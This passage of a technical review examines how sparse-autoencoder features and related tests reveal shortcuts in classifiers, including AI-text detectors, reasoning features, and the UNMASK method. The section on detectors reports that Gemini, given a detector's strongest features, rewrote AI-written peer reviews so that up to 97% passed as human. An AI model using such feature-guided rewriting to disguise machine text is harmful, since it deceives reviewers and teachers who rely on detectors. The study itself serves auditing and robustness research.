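Here p(i) is the share of texts in which feature i fires, and p(i, j) is the share in which both features fire. NPMI is 0 for unrelated features and 1 for features that always occur together. For example, if each feature fires in 20 of 1,000 texts and both fire in 10, NPMI is log 25 / log 100 ≈ 0.70. Around 60,000 labelled features give almost two billion pairs, many of them trivial, such as "dog" and "pet". The researchers therefore keep only pairs with a high NPMI whose descriptions differ in meaning.

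They tested this by adding ten texts with planted combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis or baseball rules in slang, to 990 ordinary texts. The SAE method recovered the combinations. A language model asked to find correlations in the same texts found them only sometimes, depending on the order of the texts. On real data, the pairs from the SAE held up better against a language model's judgements of how often each concept occurred than those from a correlated topic model, which relies on word counts. This is the best evidence for using SAEs to find patterns in data that simpler tools miss.

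The real pairs include offensive language paired with mentions of race, gender or religion in a collection of internet comments. A toxicity classifier trained on such comments could learn to treat the mention of a group as a sign of abuse. Features from Llama can't show whether the classifier does this. *UNMASK* (2026) first looks for artefacts in the data, then tests which ones the classifier relies on.

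### Detectors of AI-written text

The final full stop in the ChatGPT dataset is a simple case of a problem that matters more widely, because people use detectors of AI-written text to check student essays and peer reviews. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2-2B as a detector and trained SAEs on four of its layers. They had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite describe each feature and then use the description to predict how strongly the feature fires on other texts. They kept only the features whose descriptions passed this test and trained a logistic regression on them. On average, about 42 features contributed to the prediction for a document, which is few enough for a person to read.

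They also built two versions on Gemma-2-2B without fine-tuning it, one with ready-made SAEs and one with SAEs adapted to the task's texts. The table gives the F1 scores of detectors trained on COLING, a large collection of texts from humans and 41 language models. Gram2vec is a simple baseline that uses counts of punctuation marks, parts of speech and other grammatical attributes.

| Detector | COLING, same kind of data | COLING, new data, set 1 | COLING, new data, set 2 | RAID, another collection |
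|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gram2vec | 77.9% | 73.1% | 72.0% | 73.5% |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 98.0% | 86.8% | 75.2% | 89.3% |
| Features of fine-tuned Gemma | 96.8% | 84.8% | 75.4% | 93.2% |
| Features of original Gemma, ready-made SAEs | 89.4% | 88.6% | 80.9% | 89.8% |
| Features of original Gemma, adapted SAEs | 91.0% | 94.2% | 92.2% | 91.7% |

The fine-tuned detector scored 23 points lower on the harder set of new data than on familiar data, and the classifier built on its features dropped almost as much. The classifiers built on the original Gemma scored lower on familiar data but dropped much less, especially the one with adapted SAEs. Fine-tuning probably taught the detector cues that work mainly on the training collection.

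This doesn't show that SAEs make detectors more robust, because the advantage may come from leaving the language model unchanged. A plain linear probe on the original Gemma's activations would separate the two explanations, but Dugan and colleagues don't report one. Kantamneni and colleagues' results suggest that such a probe might do just as well. Dugan and colleagues also note that the training and test collections share sources such as arXiv and Wikipedia, so the test data aren't entirely new.

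Reading the features turned up questionable cues in COLING. In the version with adapted SAEs, the most influential feature fires on phrases such as "As an AI language model". With ready-made SAEs, the top features concern HTML code and software licences, which are topics more than writing styles.

The researchers found a clearer problem in a dataset of peer reviews for machine-learning conferences. Every detector they trained on it was nearly perfect, and even gram2vec had an F1 of 99.6% on reviews written by GPT-4o. This made them suspect that the dataset contained an easy giveaway, so they used the SAE features to look for it. The table lists some of the most influential cues and how many reviews contained each.

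| Cue, as described by Gemini | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---:|---:|
| Double colon after a bold heading | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list or string | 7 | 22,541 |
| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| "I" at the start of a sentence | 78,205 | 10,209 |
| "Seem" or "seems" to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a full stop | 45,779 | 30 |

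The simple baseline revealed a problem with the dataset, and the SAE features identified the specific cues. Counts of words and punctuation would probably have identified most of them too, since several are single words or symbols. A text search is still worthwhile for checking the feature descriptions. For example, it would be odd if tens of thousands of AI reviews almost never ended a sentence with a parenthesis, so the parenthesis feature may respond to something narrower than Gemini's description.

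To check that the cues mattered, Dugan and colleagues had Gemini rewrite documents to remove one described feature at a time. The effect of rewriting correlated with the effect of setting the feature to zero, more strongly on peer reviews (0.69 to 0.81) than on COLING (0.36 to 0.62). When given a list of a detector's strongest features for each review and up to three attempts to remove them, Gemini made 22% to 97% of the AI reviews pass as human, depending on the detector version. A plain request to make the text sound more human succeeded for at most 8.7% of documents.

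These cues influence the new classifiers, but it is harder to say which are shortcuts. Dugan and colleagues argue that a formatting habit is fair evidence if a language model shows it in every context. The double colon probably fails this test, because another model or a slightly different prompt could easily produce reviews without it. Indeed, detectors trained on Llama's reviews generally did worse than those trained on GPT-4o's when tested on reviews from three other language models. The word "seems" may be a more durable cue because it reflects how human reviewers hedge, but an AI can imitate that too.

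### Good reasoning or a complete answer

Features can also have sensible meanings even when something else accounts for the difference between the classes. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features for good reasoning, using solutions that language models had written during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which each solution receives a numerical reward. They labelled 1,000 solutions with high rewards "good" and 1,000 with low rewards "bad", then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

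The features appeared to separate the two classes well only after the researchers selected those that differed most between the classes and compressed them with UMAP. This raised the silhouette score from 0.005, for all the features together, to 0.79. The score compares each example's distance to its own class with its distance to the other, and ranges from near 0 for classes that overlap completely to near 1 for well-separated ones. The selection is circular, because the researchers chose features for separating the classes and then measured the separation on the same examples.

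Two of the selected features had plausible meanings. One fired on mathematical symbols and words such as "matrix", and the other on "think", "formula", "remember" and similar words. From these features alone, an analyst could have concluded that the SAE had found signs of careful reasoning.

Simpler tests revealed the confound. A classifier based on TF-IDF scores of words and short phrases, with no access to the model's activations, separated good solutions from bad ones with an AUC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Its strongest signs of a good solution included "boxed", "final answer" and "therefore". Nagilla and colleagues then counted such signs directly. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the good solutions and 69% of the bad ones, and a marker that closes the reasoning part appeared in 100% of the good solutions and 83% of the bad ones. The median length was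 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. A classifier that used only these two cues and the length of the text had an AUC of 0.70.

Much of the difference between "good" and "bad" is therefore whether the solution was complete. This is unsurprising if the reward depends on a final answer that a program can check, since an unfinished solution is unlikely to earn it.

As a further control, the researchers ran the same 2,000 solutions through an SAE that others had trained on ordinary text. None of its features passed the selection threshold, and the 50 that differed most gave a silhouette score of only 0.02 after the same compression. The score of 0.79 therefore depended on training an SAE on these solutions. The rewards may not have mattered, though, because any SAE trained on this kind of text might have produced the same separation. Training one on solutions not selected by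 reward would test this.

Completeness may not be the whole explanation either, because the TF-IDF classifier still had an AUC of 0.83 after the researchers deleted digits and the words and markers that signal an answer. The remaining words could reflect the quality of the reasoning, or the topic, if problems in some areas of mathematics are harder and earn lower rewards. One could test this by comparing high-reward and low-reward complete solutions to the same problems and seeing which features still differ.

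## Whether a feature marks a relation or a single token

Marmello concludes that his SAEs revealed "structural relations exploited by the model". A relation between tokens can mean three things: different tokens activate the same feature, a token activates a feature only in some contexts, or two tokens have a joint effect on the output. Each can hold without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

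A feature may also mark only a single token. If it fires on "filename" wherever the word occurs and on nothing else, an analyst learns little more from it than from a word search. Such a feature can still expose a shortcut, since a single word can be one, but LIME finds single words with much less work.

### Tokens that share a feature

The list of tokens that activate a feature is direct evidence of a shared group if it includes the weaker activations. Marmello's feature seemed specific to "throw" and "raise" until the removal test also found "end" and "def". Swapping tokens would strengthen the evidence. If replacing "public" with "private" in a Java method leaves the feature's strength unchanged, but replacing it with "static" turns the feature off, the feature covers access modifiers rather than any keyword in that position.

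The token lists support this kind of relation in both classifiers, even without swaps. Marmello found access modifiers together in the programming-language classifier and SQL-injection tokens together in the HTTP classifier. Some features in the HTTP classifier also seemed to fire on particular ranges of numbers. He infers that the tokens in each series carry similar information for the HTTP classifier.

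But the groups also depend on the width of the SAE. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) gave GPT-2 Small each token in its vocabulary separately, preceded by a start marker, and recorded which features fired strongly. Features of medium-sized SAEs fired on several tokens each, while those of wider SAEs increasingly fired on specific tokens. The most common tokens had their own features, and less common ones shared a feature with tokens of similar meaning.

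The access modifiers that share a feature at width 3,072 in Marmello's work might have three separate features at width 24,576. Separate features wouldn't show that the classifier treats the words as unrelated, because the classifier would be the same at both widths. Marmello reports that "public" and "protected" were prominent in all his SAEs for this classifier, but he doesn't report whether a single feature covered both words in each SAE.

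Dooms and Wilhelm estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in the public GPT-2 SAEs they studied mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. They attribute this to the training text, in which some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as others. An SAE reduces its total error most by reconstructing these frequent sequences well. Nearby tokens also determine much of an activation, and in GPT-2 Small the last three were generally enough to approximate it.

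In layer 8, about 24% of the features didn't fire on any token presented alone. A minority didn't fire on any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these features seemed to have more interesting meanings.

The percentages may not carry over to BERT-type classifiers. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the first activations in every training text reflect only one or two tokens. In BERT, even the first activation can reflect the whole input. Programming keywords and standard HTTP headers are so common, though, that an SAE would still benefit from features for them. The single-token test would take only about 50,000 very short inputs on a classifier with RoBERTa's vocabulary.

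Dooms and Wilhelm also propose a remedy, which adds a learned vector T(t) for each token t to the SAE's reconstruction:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ + T(t)

The table of vectors represents what a token contributes in every context, and the features represent the rest. In these SAEs, fewer than 5% of the features fired on any single token. The researchers also rated 20 features from each of several SAEs, without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). TopK features averaged 1.7 without the table and 3.0 with it, but the researchers call this result preliminary because the sample is so small.

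The table would be a disadvantage if the shortcut were a single word. If a classifier relied on "filename" alone, the table could absorb the word, and no feature would represent it. This type of SAE is therefore better suited to finding relations after a simpler method has checked the single words.

### Tokens that fire a feature only in some contexts

Averaging a feature's strength over all occurrences of a token can hide the feature's dependence on context. Suppose feature A fires at 3.0 on the "end" that closes a Ruby function and not at all on a variable named "end", while feature B fires at 1.5 on every "end". If the two uses are equally common, both features average 1.5 on "end". Marmello's token-level display averaged scores this way, so A and B would have looked the same.

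He reports that in the wider SAEs two features could fire on the same word in different contexts. This suggests that the features depend on context, but he gives no examples or counts and doesn't identify which other tokens made the difference. One could find them by keeping the word fixed and deleting its neighbours one at a time. If deleting the "def" above an "end" stops a feature from firing on "end", the feature links those two tokens. If the feature stops firing only after most of the surrounding Ruby code is replaced with Python, it probably tracks the language as a whole.

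In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping the tokens but removing their usual context. They studied six general language models. For each layer they tested, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between step-by-step reasoning and ordinary web text. Other researchers have interpreted features selected this way as signs of reasoning.

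The team then inserted each feature's top tokens into ordinary text. They tried three single tokens, two pairs, one sequence of three, and tokens together with the words that usually precede them. A feature that depends on the context of reasoning should hardly respond to a few stray tokens. They measured the response with Cohen's d:

d = (average activation with the tokens − average activation without them) / pooled standard deviation

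In the main experiments, which covered three of the models, 45% to 90% of the features had a d of at least 0.2, the conventional threshold for a small effect, and 23% to 66% had a large effect, with a d of at least 0.8. In the two Gemma 2 models, at most 8% of the features had a large effect, and 44% to 57% counted as dependent on context.

Two details of the method may make features look more tied to single tokens than they are. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest response to any of the insertion methods, which makes the thresholds easier to reach. Also, d measures the response relative to the usual variation in the feature's activation, not relative to its activation in reasoning text. If that variation is 0.1, an average increase of 0.1 gives a d of 1, even if the feature's activation reaches 5 in reasoning text.

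They also measured how much of each feature's activation came from its top 30 tokens. These tokens accounted for more than half of the activation in 30% to 78% of the selected features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. The range was 30% to 52% on mathematics problems and 63% to 78% on general questions, so the choice of text matters a lot. The figures cover only features selected for separating reasoning from other text. A meaningful group of tokens can also fit within 30, so a feature for access modifiers would count as highly concentrated even though it marks a relation in the sense of shared membership.

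Ma and colleagues use a simplified model to explain why SAEs might favour tokens over context. They treat an activation in reasoning text as the sum of a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and the content of the reasoning, which varies randomly over many directions. The sparsity penalty lowers each strength by λ/2 and sets anything weaker than that to zero. Suppose the cue and the content each have strength 1, λ is 0.4 and the content spreads over 100 directions. The cue then keeps a strength of 0.8. The content has a typical strength of 0.1 in each direction, below the cutoff of 0.2, so the SAE loses about 99% of the content's squared length.

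The model assumes that nothing in the content recurs, so there is no pattern for a feature to capture. A link between "def" and "end" recurs in thousands of Ruby functions, so the argument doesn't rule out a feature for it. The researchers offer the model only as motivation for their experiments.

The researchers then examined 248 of the features that had barely responded to inserted tokens. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write ordinary text to activate each feature and to rephrase reasoning text to switch it off. This worked often enough that they classified none of the 248 as a true reasoning feature. Many activated on openings such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

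A feature that fires on a phrase but hardly at all on its separate words depends on context. Rephrasing would switch it off because it depends on a particular combination of words. This counts against calling it a reasoning feature, but not against saying it marks a relation between tokens. Such a feature could be useful in an audit, because a stock phrase that appears mainly under one label is a plausible shortcut for the classifier.

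*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that some features follow context. It examines features that fire on more than 10% of tokens in the language model Gemma 2 2B. Some of these track how far a token is from the start of its sentence or paragraph. Others, in the middle layers, fire on long runs of text and form pairs with nearly opposite directions. One such pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. A list of top tokens from many texts would make these features look random.

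To test this interpretation, Sun and colleagues had the model continue a text while they strengthened one feature of a pair. A second language model then judged which feature's passages the continuation resembled more. For the pairs that responded best, 2% to 5% of the judgements were "unclear" when the passages came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These features therefore seem to represent different things in different texts. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the features could also have a general meaning that is hard to recognise.

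Marmello's TF-IDF filter would tend to hide features like these. His feature 10480 for Ruby may be one of them.

### Graphs of neighbouring tokens

Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, tried to capture more of the context by describing each feature with a graph instead of a list. They studied 2,048 features from one GPT-2 Small SAE, using a synthetic collection of code, web addresses, messages and text in several languages. For each feature, they took the 30 tokens that appeared most often near its stronger activations and connected any two that occurred together there at least three times.

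The graphs were compared with a method based on the Weisfeiler–Lehman test, which describes each node by repeatedly combining its label with its neighbours' labels. The labels reflect how often a token occurs with the others, not which token it is. Two features that fire on different words can therefore count as similar if the surrounding tokens are connected in a similar pattern, as they might be in the function headers of two programming languages.

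The researchers sorted the features into ten clusters and labelled each feature by whether its tokens consisted mainly of symbols, letters, digits or a mixture. Purity is the share of features whose label is the most common one in their cluster.

| Basis for the clusters | Overall purity | Purity of clusters dominated by letters |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token graphs | 0.760 | 0.516 |
| Feature directions | 0.754 | 0.000 |
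| Token counts | 0.854 | 0.749 |

The value of 0.000 means that clustering by direction produced no cluster dominated by letters. Symbols dominated all ten, so the overall purity of 0.754 is the share of features labelled as symbols. Putting all 2,048 features into a single cluster would give the same score. The graphs improve on this by about 12 features, and plain token counts by about 200.

Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present the graphs as a complement to token counts. When the researchers removed the connections, the cluster dominated by letters disappeared, so the connections affect the result. But purity is a poor test of whether the graphs capture relations, because the labels depend only on the characters in the tokens. A better test would use features known to respond to particular code templates and check whether the graphs group them by template.

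The graphs also can't show that a feature depends on the connected tokens. "def" and an opening parenthesis occur together in almost every Python function, so the graph of any feature that fires near function headers will probably connect them. Deleting the parenthesis and measuring the feature again would show whether the feature depends on it. An easier first step would be to build a second graph from places where the same tokens occur but the feature doesn't fire, and look for connections that appear in only one of the two.

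### Tokens with a joint effect

Two tokens have a joint effect when their combined influence on the output differs from the sum of their separate influences. Suppose a classifier gives a function a Ruby score of 0.2 with neither "def" nor "end", 0.5 with only "def", 1.0 with only "end" and 3.0 with both. The interaction is

score with both − score with "def" − score with "end" + score with neither

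= 3.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.7

"def" alone adds 0.3 and "end" alone adds 0.8. If these effects added up, the score with both words would be 1.3, but it is 1.7 higher than that. This would be sensible, since "def" also opens Python functions and "end" can be a variable name, while the two together point much more clearly to Ruby.

A list of top-activating tokens can't show the interaction. A second classifier could give the same scores except for a score of 1.3 when both words are present. The two classifiers could be identical at the layer where the SAE is applied, with one feature for "def" and another for "end". Their token lists would then be identical too, because the classifiers differ only in later layers. A single feature that fires on both words, like Marmello's error-signalling feature, is equally compatible with either classifier.

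SHAP scores don't reveal it either. With only these two words to score, SHAP divides the interaction equally between them, which gives 0.3 + 0.85 = 1.15 for "def" and 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65 for "end". A classifier in which the words had separate effects of those sizes would produce the same scores.

The interaction can also be negative, which usually means the words are redundant. If either of two words alone raises a score from 0.2 to 3.0 and both together raise it to 3.1, the interaction is 3.1 − 3.0 − 3.0 + 0.2 = −2.7. Deleting one word from a text that contains both would hardly change the score, although the classifier relies on them.

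One should compute the interaction from the scores before softmax turns them into probabilities, because softmax can create an interaction that the scores don't have. For example, suppose a classifier has two labels, and the first label's score minus the second's is −4 with neither word, −2 with only one and 0 with both. The two words' effects on this difference add up exactly, so there is no interaction. But the probabilities of the first label are 0.02, 0.12 (with either word alone) and 0.50, which give an interaction of 0.28.

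Marmello didn't test for joint effects. He deleted up to 50 of a feature's tokens together, which compares a text with all of them to one with none. In the Ruby example, this would show a drop from 3.0 to 0.2, but the same 2.8 drop would occur if "def" added 1.0 and "end" added 1.8 independently. The jointly trained byte masks for network traffic can keep bytes that matter only in combination, and CircuitLasso links features that occur together, but neither measures the interaction.

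Testing every pair is impractical with many tokens, since even 50 tokens make 1,225 pairs. SAE features could narrow down which pairs to test if the classifier combines the words before the layer the SAE is applied to. A feature might then fire on the CLS token only when both words are present, and one could apply the interaction formula to its strength in the four versions of the text. But the SAE's own threshold can produce the same result. If each word adds 1 to the encoder's sum and the bias is −1.5, the feature fires at 0.5 with both words and not at all otherwise, even though the words' effects on the classifier's activations only add up. The classifier's score must therefore show the interaction as well.

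Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looked for interactions between features instead of tokens. An SAE rebuilds an activation as a sum of separate contributions, so anything that depends on a combination of features may end up in the reconstruction error. Claflin trained a second model to predict this error from the features. It has a linear part and a part that multiplies features in pairs:

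½ [(Σ vᵢfᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢfᵢ)²] = Σ (vᵢfᵢ)(vⱼfⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

Here vᵢ is a learned list of numbers for feature i, and these lists are multiplied position by position. A pair contributes only when both of its features fire. If two features have strengths of 2 and 3 and v is 1 for both, the left side gives ½(25 − 13) = 6, which is 2 × 3.

On the language model OpenLLaMA-3B, the second model reduced the reconstruction error by 23%. The pairwise part supplied only 4.5% of this correction, and the linear part supplied the rest. Most of what the second model recovered was therefore additive information that a larger SAE might have captured. The remaining 77% of the error could still contain interactions that the second model missed.

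Training the SAE and the second model together gave a similar result. Claflin measured how much the language model's predictions changed when the reconstruction replaced the original activations. The linear part reduced this change by 50.9% and the pairwise part by 8.6%. Both together reduced it by 51.9%, only one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

Claflin also tested whether such interactions affect the output, using another SAE that had 7,500 features and was trained on the second model's internal values. Claflin chose a feature that responded strongly to differences in formality and emotion, changed its strength, and measured the scores of four groups of output words: formal or casual, and emotional or neutral. The combined effect of formality and emotion differed from the sum of their separate effects (F = 5.06, p = 0.027).

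This is weak evidence for a joint effect like the one in the Ruby example. The two factors in the test describe the output words, so the result shows that the feature affects some groups of words differently from others, not that two parts of the input change the output together. The result also comes mainly from one selected feature and, given its p-value, needs replication.

A direct test of the HTTP classifier would need only four versions of a request: a directory traversal attack with a parameter called "filename", a copy with the parameter renamed to "id", a copy with `../` replaced by an ordinary folder name, and a copy with both changes. If the directory-traversal score is high only when "filename" and `../` are both present, the classifier relies on a sensible combination. If the score stays high without `../`, the parameter's name alone is enough, as Marmello's misclassified request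 suggests. Repeating the test on many requests would show which result is typical.

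## How to test that a classifier relies on a feature

One way to test reliance is to rewrite a request without "filename" or `../`. The studies in the previous sections used five kinds of test, and a positive result means something different in each. To call a pattern a shortcut, an analyst needs evidence that the classifier relies on it and that it fails outside the training data.

| Test | What a positive result shows | How it can mislead |
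|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a label | The pattern could help a classifier on these data | The classifier may not use it |
| Token removal | The output depends on these tokens | The remaining text may be unnatural |
| Feature ablation | The output depends on what the SAE assigns to this feature | The SAE may have captured only part of the pattern |
| Counterfactual edit | The output depends on the pattern in natural text | The edit may change the true label or other patterns |
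| Data where the pattern no longer predicts the label | The classifier makes errors where the pattern points to the wrong label | The data may differ in other ways too |

The first four tests can't distinguish a shortcut from a reliable cue, such as "def" in Python, because both could give positive results on all four. Telling them apart requires measuring how reliably the cue predicts the correct label on the inputs the classifier will receive in use.

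### How the tests can mislead

Correlation is the quickest test because it covers every feature at once, but it provides no evidence about what the classifier uses. Neither does a description based on the texts that most activate a feature. Liu and Deng (2026) point out in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* that such a description can be accurate without showing what changes in the model when we switch the feature off.

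Removing a token tests the classifier, but often on text unlike anything in its training data. Deleting "filename" from `/view?filename=report.txt` leaves `/view?=report.txt`, in which the parameter has no name. If the prediction changes, the cause may be the broken syntax rather than the missing word. Replacing the word with a neutral one, as in `/view?item=report.txt`, avoids this problem.

Feature ablation leaves the text intact, but its result depends on the SAE. If the SAE has split a pattern among several features, or left part of it in the reconstruction error, ablating one feature will understate the classifier's reliance on the pattern. If the classifier's later layers receive the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations, researchers also have to separate the effect of the ablation from that of the reconstruction error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with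 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this in an image classifier by comparing each ablation with the reconstruction in which no feature is ablated. Ablating one of eight selected features across the whole image lowered the correct class's score by 0.098 on average, while ablating random features had almost no effect. A feature whose effect is clearly larger than the control's can still matter little on its own. With two classes, for example, a drop of 0.098 would lower a probability of 60% only to about 58%.

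An ablation may also disrupt the model generally. To check for this in a small artificial model, *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) divides the drop in the output that a feature should affect by the average change in the other outputs. A ratio near 1 means the ablation isn't specific. For the HTTP classifier, one could compare the drop in the XSS score with the changes in the scores for the other labels.

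Counterfactual edits keep the text natural but usually change more than one thing. If replacing "idiot" with a polite word makes a toxic comment harmless, the toxicity score should fall.

Accuracy on new data can also fall for reasons unrelated to the pattern. Suppose the HTTP classifier is right about 95% of requests from its original sites but only 70% from a new one. If it is right about 93% of the new site's requests without "filename" but only 30% of those with it, the word is a likely cause. If accuracy is about 70% in both groups, something else caused the drop. ShortcutCatcher links the drop in accuracy to particular input fields by removing them and retraining the classifier, but the retrained classifier may not use the same patterns as the original.

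### Matched controls

Marmello compared removing a feature's tokens only with removing random tokens. A stricter comparison can give a much smaller effect. Suppose 200 requests activate a feature. Removing the feature's tokens changes 60 predictions, and removing the same number of random tokens changes 20. Removing other tokens that are equally frequent and equally associated with the label changes 55. The feature's tokens then have an effect 20 percentage points larger than that of random tokens, but only 2.5 points larger than that of matched tokens.

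The difference between 60 and 55 could easily be chance. All three removals use the same 200 requests, so the comparison depends on the requests where the removals disagree. In the clearest possible case, removing the feature's tokens changes all 55 predictions that removing the matched tokens changes, plus five more. If each of these five was equally likely to go either way, all five would go the same way about 6% of the time. In practice, the removals would disagree on more requests, in both directions, which would make the difference even less convincing.

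Removing the feature's tokens changed the classifier's prediction for 60 requests, so the classifier doesn't ignore them. But the small excess, 2.5 points, means that the SAE was no better at finding influential tokens than a table of token frequencies by label would have been. An analyst looking for shortcuts should still follow up the 60 requests, but should judge whether SAEs are worth using by the excess.

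The matched tokens have to occur in the same 200 requests, because deleting a token from a request that doesn't contain it does nothing. They also shouldn't activate the feature. Any one set may be unusual, so it is better to draw many sets and check how often their effect reaches 60.

Ablations need matched controls as well, because subtracting a long vector from an activation can change the output whatever the vector represents. Liu and Deng compared ablating each target feature with ablating a control feature that fired at the same position and contributed a vector of the same length. They chose target features closely tied to particular words and measured the effect on the score of each target's main word in the language models Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ablating the target had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder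 Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) uses five controls of matched strength per feature and also finds larger effects for the targets.

These controls rule out the size of the vector as the explanation, but they are a weak test because the control feature has no particular reason to affect the measured output, which is the target feature's own word. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, at least 99.96% of the control ablations left that word's rank among the candidate words within a factor of two of its original value. For a classifier, the output would be the label's score, and a demanding control would be another feature that fires equally strongly on the same tokens and correlates equally with the label.

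### UNMASK

*UNMASK*, by Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava, combines several of these tests in an automated procedure that doesn't use SAEs. Its main application is MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the classifier has to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither.

First, the language model GPT-4o receives small batches of texts without their labels and proposes superficial patterns. It writes each as a short Python expression that is true or false for any text, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word from this list". A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the expressions match their descriptions. On 5,000 MNLI pairs, GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns. Removing faulty and duplicate patterns left 172.

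A statistical filter then looks for patterns associated with a label, using the odds ratio to measure the association. For example, the odds of a contradiction were 2.86 times as high with a negation word as without one. The filter corrects for the large number of patterns tested and requires each association to appear again in a separate part of the data. It kept ten patterns. All ten also passed a screening of the classifiers' errors, which checks whether a classifier predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the true label is different.

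To test reliance, GPT-4o rewrites texts to remove a pattern with as few changes as possible. The Python expression confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new text without knowing the original label. If the two labels differ, GPT-4o tries again. For each accepted rewrite, the procedure computes

Δpⱼ = p(label | edited text j) − p(label | original text j)

Here "label" means the label associated with the pattern. If BERT gives "contradiction" a probability of 0.90 before the edit and 0.80 after it, the shift is −10 percentage points. Comparing each text with its own edited version cancels the large differences between texts. Ravuru and Srivastava count the classifier as relying on a pattern if the average drop is more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test gives p < 0.01.

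By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six, and each result was the same in three training runs. Edits that removed word overlap between the two sentences had the largest effects, lowering the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points.

The pattern that failed on both models had the highest odds ratio, 10.01. It pairs a word like "always" in the first sentence with one like "never" in the second. Its average shift was −7.4 points, almost the same as the −7.9 for negation words, which passed. But this test had only 27 edited texts, compared with 421 for negation, so the result is better called undecided, though the researchers take it as evidence that a strong association in the data doesn't guarantee reliance. Clearer evidence for that claim comes from a pattern with an odds ratio of 5.39, which had practically no effect on RoBERTa across 78 edited texts,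 although BERT relied on it.

As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava applied the method to BERT classifiers of film reviews, where the patterns were words such as "excellent" and "terrible". It found no reliance on any of the 13 patterns with enough examples to test. A more likely explanation than the one they had in mind is that the reviews are redundant. An edited review must still be negative after "terrible" is removed, so it normally contains other negative words that keep the prediction unchanged. They had expected the result because such words express what the classifier should detect, but a test of reliance should find reliance on valid signs too.

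Results on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, show that the method doesn't single out shortcuts. Removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of the ten patterns, lowering BERT's probability of toxicity by 66.8 points, although an insult is arguably a sound sign of toxicity. When a comment contained several patterns, the edits removed them together, so 66.8 points is an upper limit for the insults alone.

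### What happens on data that contradict the pattern

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested whether the patterns cause errors. They used HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words whether or not the first entails the second. "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge" would be such a pair. BERT was right on 52.4% of HANS, and it labeled over 90% of the pairs without entailment as entailment. Together with the edits, this is good evidence that BERT uses word overlap as a shortcut.

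To repair BERT, the researchers trained it alongside a small model that received only the patterns, so that BERT gained little from learning them. They also gave more weight to rare combinations of pattern and label. This raised accuracy on HANS by 12.6 points to 65.0%, although the result varied by several points between training runs. The repaired classifier was still right on only 19% to 55% of the pairs without entailment, depending on the type of sentence. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

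Another repair was to retrain only the final layer on data in which each pattern was equally common with every label. This reduced the average probability shift on BERT by 62% but didn't make the classifier more robust on the sentence-pair tests, so a smaller shift from the edits isn't enough to show that a repair has worked.

On CivilComments, the same repair raised worst-group accuracy (the lowest accuracy among 16 combinations of toxicity label and demographic group) from 59.0% to 71.8% for BERT and from 55.7% to 72.1% for RoBERTa. An earlier study had reached 70.1% using groups labelled by hand. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o's proposals with a ranking of single words, BERT reached only 68.2%. The ten top-ranked words were all insults, while GPT-4o's patterns included mentions of religion, ethnicity and sexual orientation.

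### What SAE features could add to UNMASK

UNMASK can find only patterns that GPT-4o proposes and that a short expression can capture. Ravuru and Srivastava name topic and style as shortcuts it would miss. They also applied the proposal and filtering steps to a benchmark of preferences between chatbot answers. In one part of the benchmark, none of the 95 proposed patterns passed the filtering, and they couldn't tell whether there was nothing to find or the expressions were too limited.

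SAE features could supply additional candidates. A rule such as "feature 9570 fires above 0.3 somewhere in the request" is also true or false for any text, so it could go through the same filter. Nobody would have to think of the pattern beforehand or know how to write it as code, which could help with cues such as tone.

Correcting for the number of tests would be even more important. With 12,288 features and 21 labels, there are 258,048 possible associations. Without correction, about 12,900 would look significant at the usual 5% threshold even if none were real. The editing step would also be harder, because the language model can't remove a feature without some description of it.

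An analyst could then check edits against ablations. Suppose removing a pattern from the text lowers the label's probability by 20 points. If ablating the feature in the original text lowers it by 18, the feature probably accounts for most of the effect. If ablation lowers it by only 2, the classifier relies on something in the removed text that this feature doesn't capture. An analyst using only UNMASK or only ablation couldn't distinguish these cases.

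### Features that miss matching inputs

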